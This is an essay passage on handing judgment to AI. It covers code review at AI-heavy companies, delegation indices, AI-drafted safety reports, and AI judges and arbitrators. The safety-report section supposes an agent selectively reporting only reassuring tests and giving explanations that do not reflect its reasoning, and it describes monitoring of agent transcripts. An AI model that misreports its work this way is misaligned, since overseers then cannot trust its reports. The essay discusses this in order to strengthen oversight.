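The two usual warning signs barely changed. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91, and the share that reversed an earlier change (a "revert") fell slightly. The review records look quite different from these figures, which on their own might lead a manager to conclude that the company was reviewing twice as much code just as well as before.

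| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The merge rate couldn't have revealed this change, since a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. The number of reverts is more informative, because bad code that passes review should lead to more of them. But developers revert only the mistakes that somebody notices. If an agent wrote permit software that treated the two-metre guidance as a fixed minimum, the program could pass all its tests. Nobody would revert it, because café owners who are refused permits don't read the code.

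He and colleagues read the stable rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such rates miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

The review figures don't prove that reviewers stopped thinking, either. About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, both before and after, and a reviewer may give such an approval after careful reading or after a glance. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, the AI-authored ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merge, which suggests that reviewers took some care over the AI code they did comment on.

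The reviewers couldn't keep up because the company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the percentages in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. This delegates the judgment as well as the work, but openly, much as Julian let governors appoint petty judges for minor cases. It is better than having a tired colleague click "approve", because the company knows which code no human has checked. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read.

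Other evidence suggests that whether people review code depends as much on who submits it as on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed pull requests with traces of AI 8.1 percentage points less often than others, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, probably because a few very productive contributors caused it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, and later fell below 30 per cent.

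*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, whereas the pattern was reversed for work done without AI. The finding about AI-assisted work is worrying because these contributors are the least likely to notice that an agent has made a poor choice.

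Hiring more reviewers is only a partial answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at that company too. In *HAIF*, a proposal for running teams of people and AI that nobody has yet tested in the field, Bara (2026) wants every AI output to have a named human owner. That would settle who is responsible for the code without giving the owner time to read it. Bara also points out that organisations adopt AI to spare their most skilled people, but checking its output requires those people's skills.

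### What it means for AI to "lead"

Two recent measures are meant to grade how much work people can hand over, or already have. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) rates 18,796 job tasks from an American database of occupations and weights them by employment in 146 countries. Anthropic rated its own AI research, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of that work, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026.

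| | Job tasks worldwide | Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure grades | What agents could do | What Claude did, according to work records |
| Who made the ratings | Two language models, with a human check of 300 tasks | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Result | 2.5% of working time fully delegable, 35.2% at least partly | 26% led by Claude in August 2026 |
| What people still do | At full delegation, assign the task and accept the result | When Claude leads, give a high-level prompt and supervise |

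(Anthropic's own September 2026 post on the pace of AI development notes that its models made the ratings.)

The two results can't be compared directly because they cover different work and the job index is stricter. It counts a task as fully delegable only if an agent finishes all of it to the standard of a competent worker, and as partly delegable if a person still has to review and correct the work before using it. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads if it completes most of a task while a person supervises, so much of that 26 per cent might count as partial delegation on the job index.

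The human check on the job index covered fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks. Its ratings agreed closely with the models' ratings, which shows that both applied the definitions in much the same way. Neither the models nor the human check tested agents on the tasks, so the agreement doesn't show that an agent would succeed.

The index also mixes technical feasibility with what the law allows. It is meant to measure only feasibility, but it records "accountability" as a barrier when a law or licence requires a human to perform or sign the work. A radiologist must read the images and sign the report, so the task can't reach full delegation however good the AI is. The 2.5 per cent may therefore be so low partly because the law already reserves some judgments for people.

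At full delegation, people are still responsible for accepting the result, but the definition doesn't require them to check it. Even if they approved every result without checking, the index would still show a human at the end.

Anthropic's "leads" level leaves more to people, at least as defined. At a higher level on the scale, an AI system would identify a problem, work out what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that level in any of the work it measured, so people still choose the problem and watch over the work. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the level below "leads", called "collaborates", as AI doing large chunks of work under close human direction. When work moves from "collaborates" to "leads", people give up that close direction, and with it many of the choices in the table about the council's study.

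How much of the judgment researchers keep depends on what "supervise" means in practice. A researcher may read everything her agents produce or only the last paragraph, and the published figures don't show which. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. These checks are meant to catch threats and worrying behaviour rather than weak research, so the 50 cases don't measure how closely researchers check results.

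gentic.news summarizes an earlier Anthropic essay, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compared people and models at choosing the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. According to the summary, people still had the advantage in deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. But an agent with only a high-level prompt has to decide by itself when to give up on an approach, unless somebody is watching closely enough to interrupt. The agent in the council's study gave up on quiet streets, which was the part the café owner most needed.

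### Approving a safety report that AI drafted

AI developers publish reports on the dangers of their own models, and they could easily have AI agents write them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for rules about when AI may do such oversight work. Legislatures have long given power to agencies that have more expertise and may have different aims, and courts have to review agency decisions they only partly understand. Caputo presents his lessons as preliminary, but they suit the problem well.

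American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its use of delegated power. Caputo suggests that AI needs similarly specific and limited tasks, and that people might keep some decisions largely for themselves, such as setting critical risk thresholds. He would let an AI system, under clear guidance, research and propose a threshold for when to run a full risk evaluation, but thinks an accountable human might still have to accept or reject it. He is more willing to let AI decide where to send a limited number of red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, as long as the AI explains its choices and a human approves very large changes.

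Suppose a developer has an agent draft the safety report on a new model, and an officer approves the report before release. The instruction "write our safety report" alone would give the agent power without a standard for using it. The officer should first write down which dangers the report must cover, what level of risk is too high, and what kind of evidence would show that the model is below that level. The agent can then run the tests, collect the results and draft the text.

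The choice of evidence matters because a report can be entirely accurate and still fail to support its conclusion. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section and thought it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because most of the tests had become too easy to be informative. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

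An officer who checked such a report against the survey would find all 16 answers correctly recorded. But the decision to base the conclusion on those answers was the more important judgment. If an agent made that decision on page 40 of a draft, the officer might approve it without realizing it was a decision.

Caputo's next lesson is that courts can oversee experts through procedure. They check that an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of later. For the safety report, the record should include the tests that the agent ran but left out, since it could run ten and report only the three reassuring ones. The officer could keep the test log outside the agent's control and compare it with the draft.

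An agent's true reasons are harder to get, because its explanation, like a chatbot's account of its own legal memo, may not describe how it reached its conclusion. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, or for monitoring its written reasoning, might give more assurance than courts get from human agencies. Liu and Liu give a reason for caution. When they inspected their main model, it still clearly represented the bad news inside the long reports, but the news barely affected its recommendation. To find out what carried the information into the recommendation, they had to alter the model's internal memory and see what changed.

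The officer can do a simpler version of this without special tools. She could remove the most alarming test result from the file, have the agent write its conclusion again, and compare the two conclusions. If the agent rates the risk equally low both times, she should ask why and approve the report only once she has an answer she could defend herself.

Caputo also recommends public participation, because the people a decision affects often know things the agency doesn't. For a safety report, outsiders would need to see the draft before the release, while their objections could still change the decision. METR published its review in May, about three months after the report's date.

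His comparison is weakest on who does the reviewing. Courts are independent of the agencies they check, but the officer works for a company that wants to release its model, and the agent may be one of the company's own products. She may have the expertise to reject the draft but not the authority. Outside reviewers could partly fill the court's role. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. Such evaluators would be more useful if they could see the agent's full log and repeat its analysis than if they received only the finished report.

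## Why keep any judgment for people?

A developer that employs an officer who can reject a safety report has to pay her salary and sometimes delay a release. If agents' reports became reliably better than anything she could write or correct, the developer might reasonably ask why it should keep employing her, and the council might ask the same about its licensing officer.

Better systems would remove many of the usual objections to AI judgment. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) calls bias, inaccuracy and opacity "easy" problems because people can imagine what a solution would look like, not because they are simple. The "hard" problem, which would remain even if those were solved, is whether a machine's ruling would have the same authority as a judge's if the two were identical word for word.

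### Somebody has to answer for the decision

Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar whose work Avery discusses, defends a rule of persons, not machines. In his view, law is a system in which people account to one another, so a responsible person must be able to explain each decision. Another legal scholar, Joshua Davis, argues that those who impose legal judgments on others must be subject to the law themselves. Unlike a program, the licensing officer has a job to lose if the council disciplines her for refusing permits out of spite, and she may one day need a permit herself.

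But the person who answers for a decision needn't be the one who made it. British ministers answer to Parliament for many decisions that civil servants made without them. A council could likewise answer for a permit program by compensating people for the program's mistakes and facing the voters. The argument shows that somebody must answer for each refusal, but not that a person must make it.

### Reasons that somebody holds

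A council that pays compensation may still be unable to tell the café owner why it refused her. Avery imagines a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. A program could process her statement and apply the rules perfectly, but he thinks a court that offers her a hearing also promises that someone will listen to her, explain what they made of her arguments and take responsibility for the explanation. W. Bradley Wendel, whom he cites, describes law as a way of giving the kinds of reasons that people owe one another.

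On this view, people who give a reason can be held to it in other cases. If the officer says that 1.8 metres is too little for wheelchairs, the café owner can ask why she approved the bakery with 1.7. The officer then has to find a difference between the two or admit that she got one of them wrong. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a similar objection to judges who ask AI models what a legal text means. It argues that a legitimate interpretation takes more than putting words on a page, and calls what the models produce "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive façade with nothing behind it.

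In an April 2026 lecture on AI judges, Eric Posner, a law professor in Chicago, objected that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. The best reply is that judges' stated reasons often don't fully reflect how they decide either. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's summary of the lecture, reports that Posner also described a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they make them. That gap can't by itself disqualify machines if it doesn't disqualify judges.

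The officer can still adopt a reason after the fact and treat it as binding next time. A program could also apply that reason to the next café, perhaps more reliably than she would. The café owner probably cares most about whether pointing out the bakery can change the result. If a program would reconsider and the owner could check that it had, she would get much of what Wendel wants for her, though not from a person who owes it to her.

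### Deliberation and a point of view

Other scholars think human deliberation is part of what makes something law. Avery traces this idea from Aristotle, who thought citizens should know how to rule as well as be ruled, to Jürgen Habermas, who thought a rule is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in rational discussion. People give words like "unreasonably" part of their meaning by continuing to argue about them. If a program settles every pavement case the same way, the townspeople may stop asking what they want their pavements for.

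Davis argues that moral judgment requires a conscious point of view from which someone weighs reasons and accepts them as their own. Avery connects this to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who wrote about cases that the rules don't settle, where a judge has to use discretion. If AI systems have no point of view, they can't exercise that discretion, even if their rulings read well.

One reply, suggested by Daniel Dennett's philosophy, is that a machine's lack of consciousness may matter less if human consciousness is a kind of illusion that the brain's information processing creates. Avery answers that people at least live inside the illusion, treating reasons as their own and accepting blame, while AI systems, in his experience, don't claim to do so. This answer is weak, because a developer could train a model to claim it, and that would not be a good reason to be more comfortable letting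 the model judge.

Legal positivists, who hold that law gets its validity from its source, have a simpler reply. If the legislature authorises a program to decide and the program follows the procedure, the decision is law. Avery is right that this avoids the question of legitimacy, but it does answer whether the decision is valid.

Hart's cases also limit how much judgment Davis's argument can justify keeping for people. If the tables would leave 40 centimetres on a busy street, nobody needs a moral point of view to refuse the permit. The officer would keep the unclear cases, such as 1.8 metres on a quiet street, provided somebody notices which ones they are.

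### The same ruling with a different author

Avery has also tested whether the public cares how much a court relies on AI. He gave people the same ruling on the use of a public park, but told some that the court had worked alone, some that it had used AI for research, and some that it had merely approved a ruling that AI had researched and drafted. People thought the ruling had the least moral authority, and was least able to influence moral beliefs, when AI had done both the research and the drafting. Using AI only for research also lowered the ratings, but by less. He found a similar pattern for statutes.

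In the third version, the court lets AI write the opinion and hardly examines the draft. Readers may have objected to the rubber-stamping rather than the drafting, and the experiment can't separate the two. A fourth version, in which AI drafts and the judge tests every paragraph, would have helped. Avery acknowledges that the studies are few and rely on surveys with modest samples.

The ratings also measure how people feel about AI now, which may change as they get used to it. And if disclosing AI research reduces a court's authority, judges have another reason not to disclose it.

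### What people lose when they stop judging

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI performs every task flawlessly once someone has set the goal. Even then, Yao argues, people need practice in five things:

- setting goals
- giving reasons
- contesting decisions
- refusing or changing a system
- taking part in the shared work through which they learn what good judgment is

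Without that practice, letters and reports keep arriving, but fewer people can explain them, challenge them or repair the system when it fails. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution".

Abdicating judgment is hard to notice because it often happens through a series of reasonable choices. A teacher has a model draft feedback because the class is too large, and a public office automates the sorting of cases because its staff can't keep up. Each choice takes away a chance to practise judgment. Yao would therefore give newcomers hard cases, give experienced staff time for borderline ones, and record where people had corrected the system.

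One objection to Yao's argument is that people often lose skills without harm. Hardly anyone still calculates with logarithm tables, as Yao concedes. A better objection is that practising on live cases can harm the applicants. If the program decides borderline permits better than a trainee does, the café owners whose applications she learns on get worse decisions. She could practise on last year's files instead and compare her answers with the program's. Yao gives a good reason to keep people in practice, but doesn't show that they need the final say in live cases.

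Yao also stipulates that the flawless AI has no rightful authority to choose goals. Most people would agree, but anyone who wants AI to choose goals would need a separate argument against it.

In *Is Human Judgment Necessary?*, Spaulding (2020) proposes a legal doctrine of non-delegation to address such concerns. He argues that people exercise judgment when they design AI systems, but that some of their most important choices are then hidden in the code. Even tools meant to improve human judgment, he says, subtly displace it. His doctrine would therefore preserve the conditions for human judgment, which seems to require more than a human signature at the end. If software has already dropped the bylaw's exception for quiet streets, an officer may make the final decision without getting to decide whether the exception applies.

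Spaulding limits his doctrine to "appropriate domains", so its value depends on which domains those are. If it covered all public decisions, the council couldn't automate parking fines, but if it covered only criminal trials, it wouldn't help the café owner.

### Judges who disagree with themselves

People who would hand over more judgment to machines can point to research, discussed by Wills, which found that even judges are swayed by the order in which they see the evidence and by whether they have to give an interim assessment. A judge's point of view does little for a defendant who is convicted because the worst evidence came last. The finding about interim assessments also raises a doubt about the advice that a reviewer should note her own answer before she opens an AI draft, since the note might influence her too.

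Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human judges. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same case.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. Law students in the original experiment had responded the same way, while the judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like a human judge, with little success.

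Posner and his collaborators later tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a drier question. Participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The University of Chicago Law School reports that human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models were completely consistent and made no mistakes.

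### What following the rules proves

These results are good evidence that AI can apply a legal rule reliably. When the question is clear and the facts are agreed, accuracy is now a poor reason to insist on a human judge.

These results are weaker evidence about whether AI would be a good judge. The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, but they note that a judge who departs from the surface reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion it gives her. They could mark the answers only because they had chosen questions with a right one, unlike the question of whether café tables obstruct a quiet street "unreasonably". The participants also received the facts in writing, so they didn't have to decide which witness to believe.

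Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges, since students follow the rules as the models do. Students' respect for precedent isn't what makes them unqualified, so the comparison is a weaker objection to AI judges than it sounds. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, leaves open whether the judges' departures from the law show fallibility or superior wisdom. Posner and Saran also leave this open, and say that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is.

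*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a shorter post under the same two authors' names, answers a question that their paper left open. It concludes that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate everything they do. The authors disclose that Claude wrote the post and that they lightly edited it. They may well agree with every word, but a reader can't tell whether they or Claude first decided to answer the question.

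Other experiments give reason to doubt that AI follows rules steadily. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions. The models' answers showed less random variation than people's, but the models weighed the rules against justice in the particular case differently than people did. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead a model to a very different conclusion.

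Different models also give different answers. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, asked various models whether a company should break a contract when doing so would be more profitable. On the same cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9 per cent of the time and another recommended it every time. Telling a model to act as an attorney made some models more likely to recommend breaking the contract and others less likely.

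A court that wants consistency therefore has to choose a model first, and with it a view of what a promise is worth. Coan and Surden (2025) link the apparent neutrality of AI legal analysis to the hope of removing subjectivity from judging, which goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. In the contract cases, whoever bought the software would still be making a subjective choice, and would make it once for everyone who came to court.

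Consistency is also worth less in close cases, because either answer is defensible. Posner said of these cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People could also argue with whoever chose the model, perhaps more usefully, since that choice would affect thousands of cases.

### Paying for a check that checks nothing

Keeping a human in charge costs money. Even at four minutes a case, the lawyers who review default judgments in Los Angeles may spend up to 2,000 hours a year on this work. The court still missed the worst defects in a random sample that researchers audited.

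A nominal reviewer also attracts blame. If a bad letter goes out, the council can blame the officer who signed it, even if the council gave her no time to read it. This protects the council and the software company more than the café owner.

The worst effect may come earlier, when the council chooses the program. If the council planned to let the program decide alone, it would presumably demand thorough tests first. Because an officer will check every letter, the council may accept a program that it would never trust unchecked. If the officer then signs whatever arrives, the program is deciding alone, and the café owner would have been better off with open automation and proper testing.

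This is a strong argument against pretending to exercise judgment, but it doesn't settle whether the council should automate the decision or give the officer enough time to make it.

### Giving each task to a person or a machine

One proposal for courts would stop people and machines from working on the same task. Courts would fully automate tasks that don't need a judge's skills, such as registering claims, transcribing hearings and removing names from published rulings. Judges would do other tasks without AI. People and machines now share some work, such as summaries, answers to questions about a case and draft rulings. Someone would have to deliberately assign each of these to either the judge or the machine, even if that means banning AI from parts of judging.

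The proposal is based on the finding that people are bad at monitoring machines. A judge who reads the file herself doesn't have to stay alert for a rare mistake in a summary, and a court that openly gives a task to a machine knows it must test the machine.

In the café case, the division might look like this.

| Task | Who does it | Judgment the task may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the pavement | The machine | Whether to measure from the kerb or from the lamp post |
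| Sorting complaints by address | The machine | Whether a complaint about the bar next door counts |
| Summarizing the file | The officer or the machine, but not both | Which facts to leave out |
| Deciding whether the tables obstruct unreasonably | The officer | All of it |

The right-hand column shows that the proposal moves the difficulty to choosing the tasks. The officer could decide the last question by herself and still get it wrong because the machine counted the bar.

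Moving the difficulty still helps. The council would decide once, in public, that complaints about other businesses don't count, and the café owner could object before anyone applied the rule to her. Now, the officer may make that choice sixty times a day without noticing.

If the council banned shared work, it would give up the cases in which people and machines work well together. Such a ban would have ruled out the AI assistant that made the Los Angeles law students more accurate. It seems more sensible to ban shared work only where tests show that the reviewers add nothing.

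### Agreeing to an AI arbitrator

People can also choose to let a machine judge their dispute. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote Arbitrus, an AI arbitrator they built. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Because they are selling it, the claim about its performance needs an independent test. The American Arbitration Association, a long-established provider of human arbitrators, has also developed an AI platform.

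Delegating judgment is morally very different when the parties consent to it. The Quebec arbitrator whose award cited invented cases failed the parties partly because they had chosen him for his own expertise. If they had agreed to an AI arbitrator, the invented cases would still have made the award a bad one, but nobody would have abandoned a duty to judge while pretending to fulfill it.

The price matters too. Two builders who disagree about $40,000 won't spend $100,000 on arbitration, but they might spend $10,000 on an AI arbitrator. Without that option, they may get no decision.

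Consent is weaker when one side writes the contract. Two companies with lawyers can compare a human arbitrator with an AI one, but an employee who must accept the standard terms to get the job can't. Gandall and colleagues call their product corporate America's dream and expect mass private adjudication to gradually outcompete public courts. If that happened, people might have no affordable human judge left to choose. By Yao's test for refusal, people aren't really free to refuse the machine if saying no brings only delay or worse service.

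A provider can also have a human arbitrator review the AI's decisions, but the parties should know what the review includes. If the reviewer reads the evidence and may reverse the result, the parties are paying for human judgment that starts from an AI draft, and they should ask how much time the reviewer gets. If the reviewer only checks names and sums, the contract should state that the AI decides the case.

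The café owner can't make such an agreement with the council. She might gladly accept a program's answer if it came by tomorrow morning, but the people who have to get past her tables haven't agreed to let a program decide.
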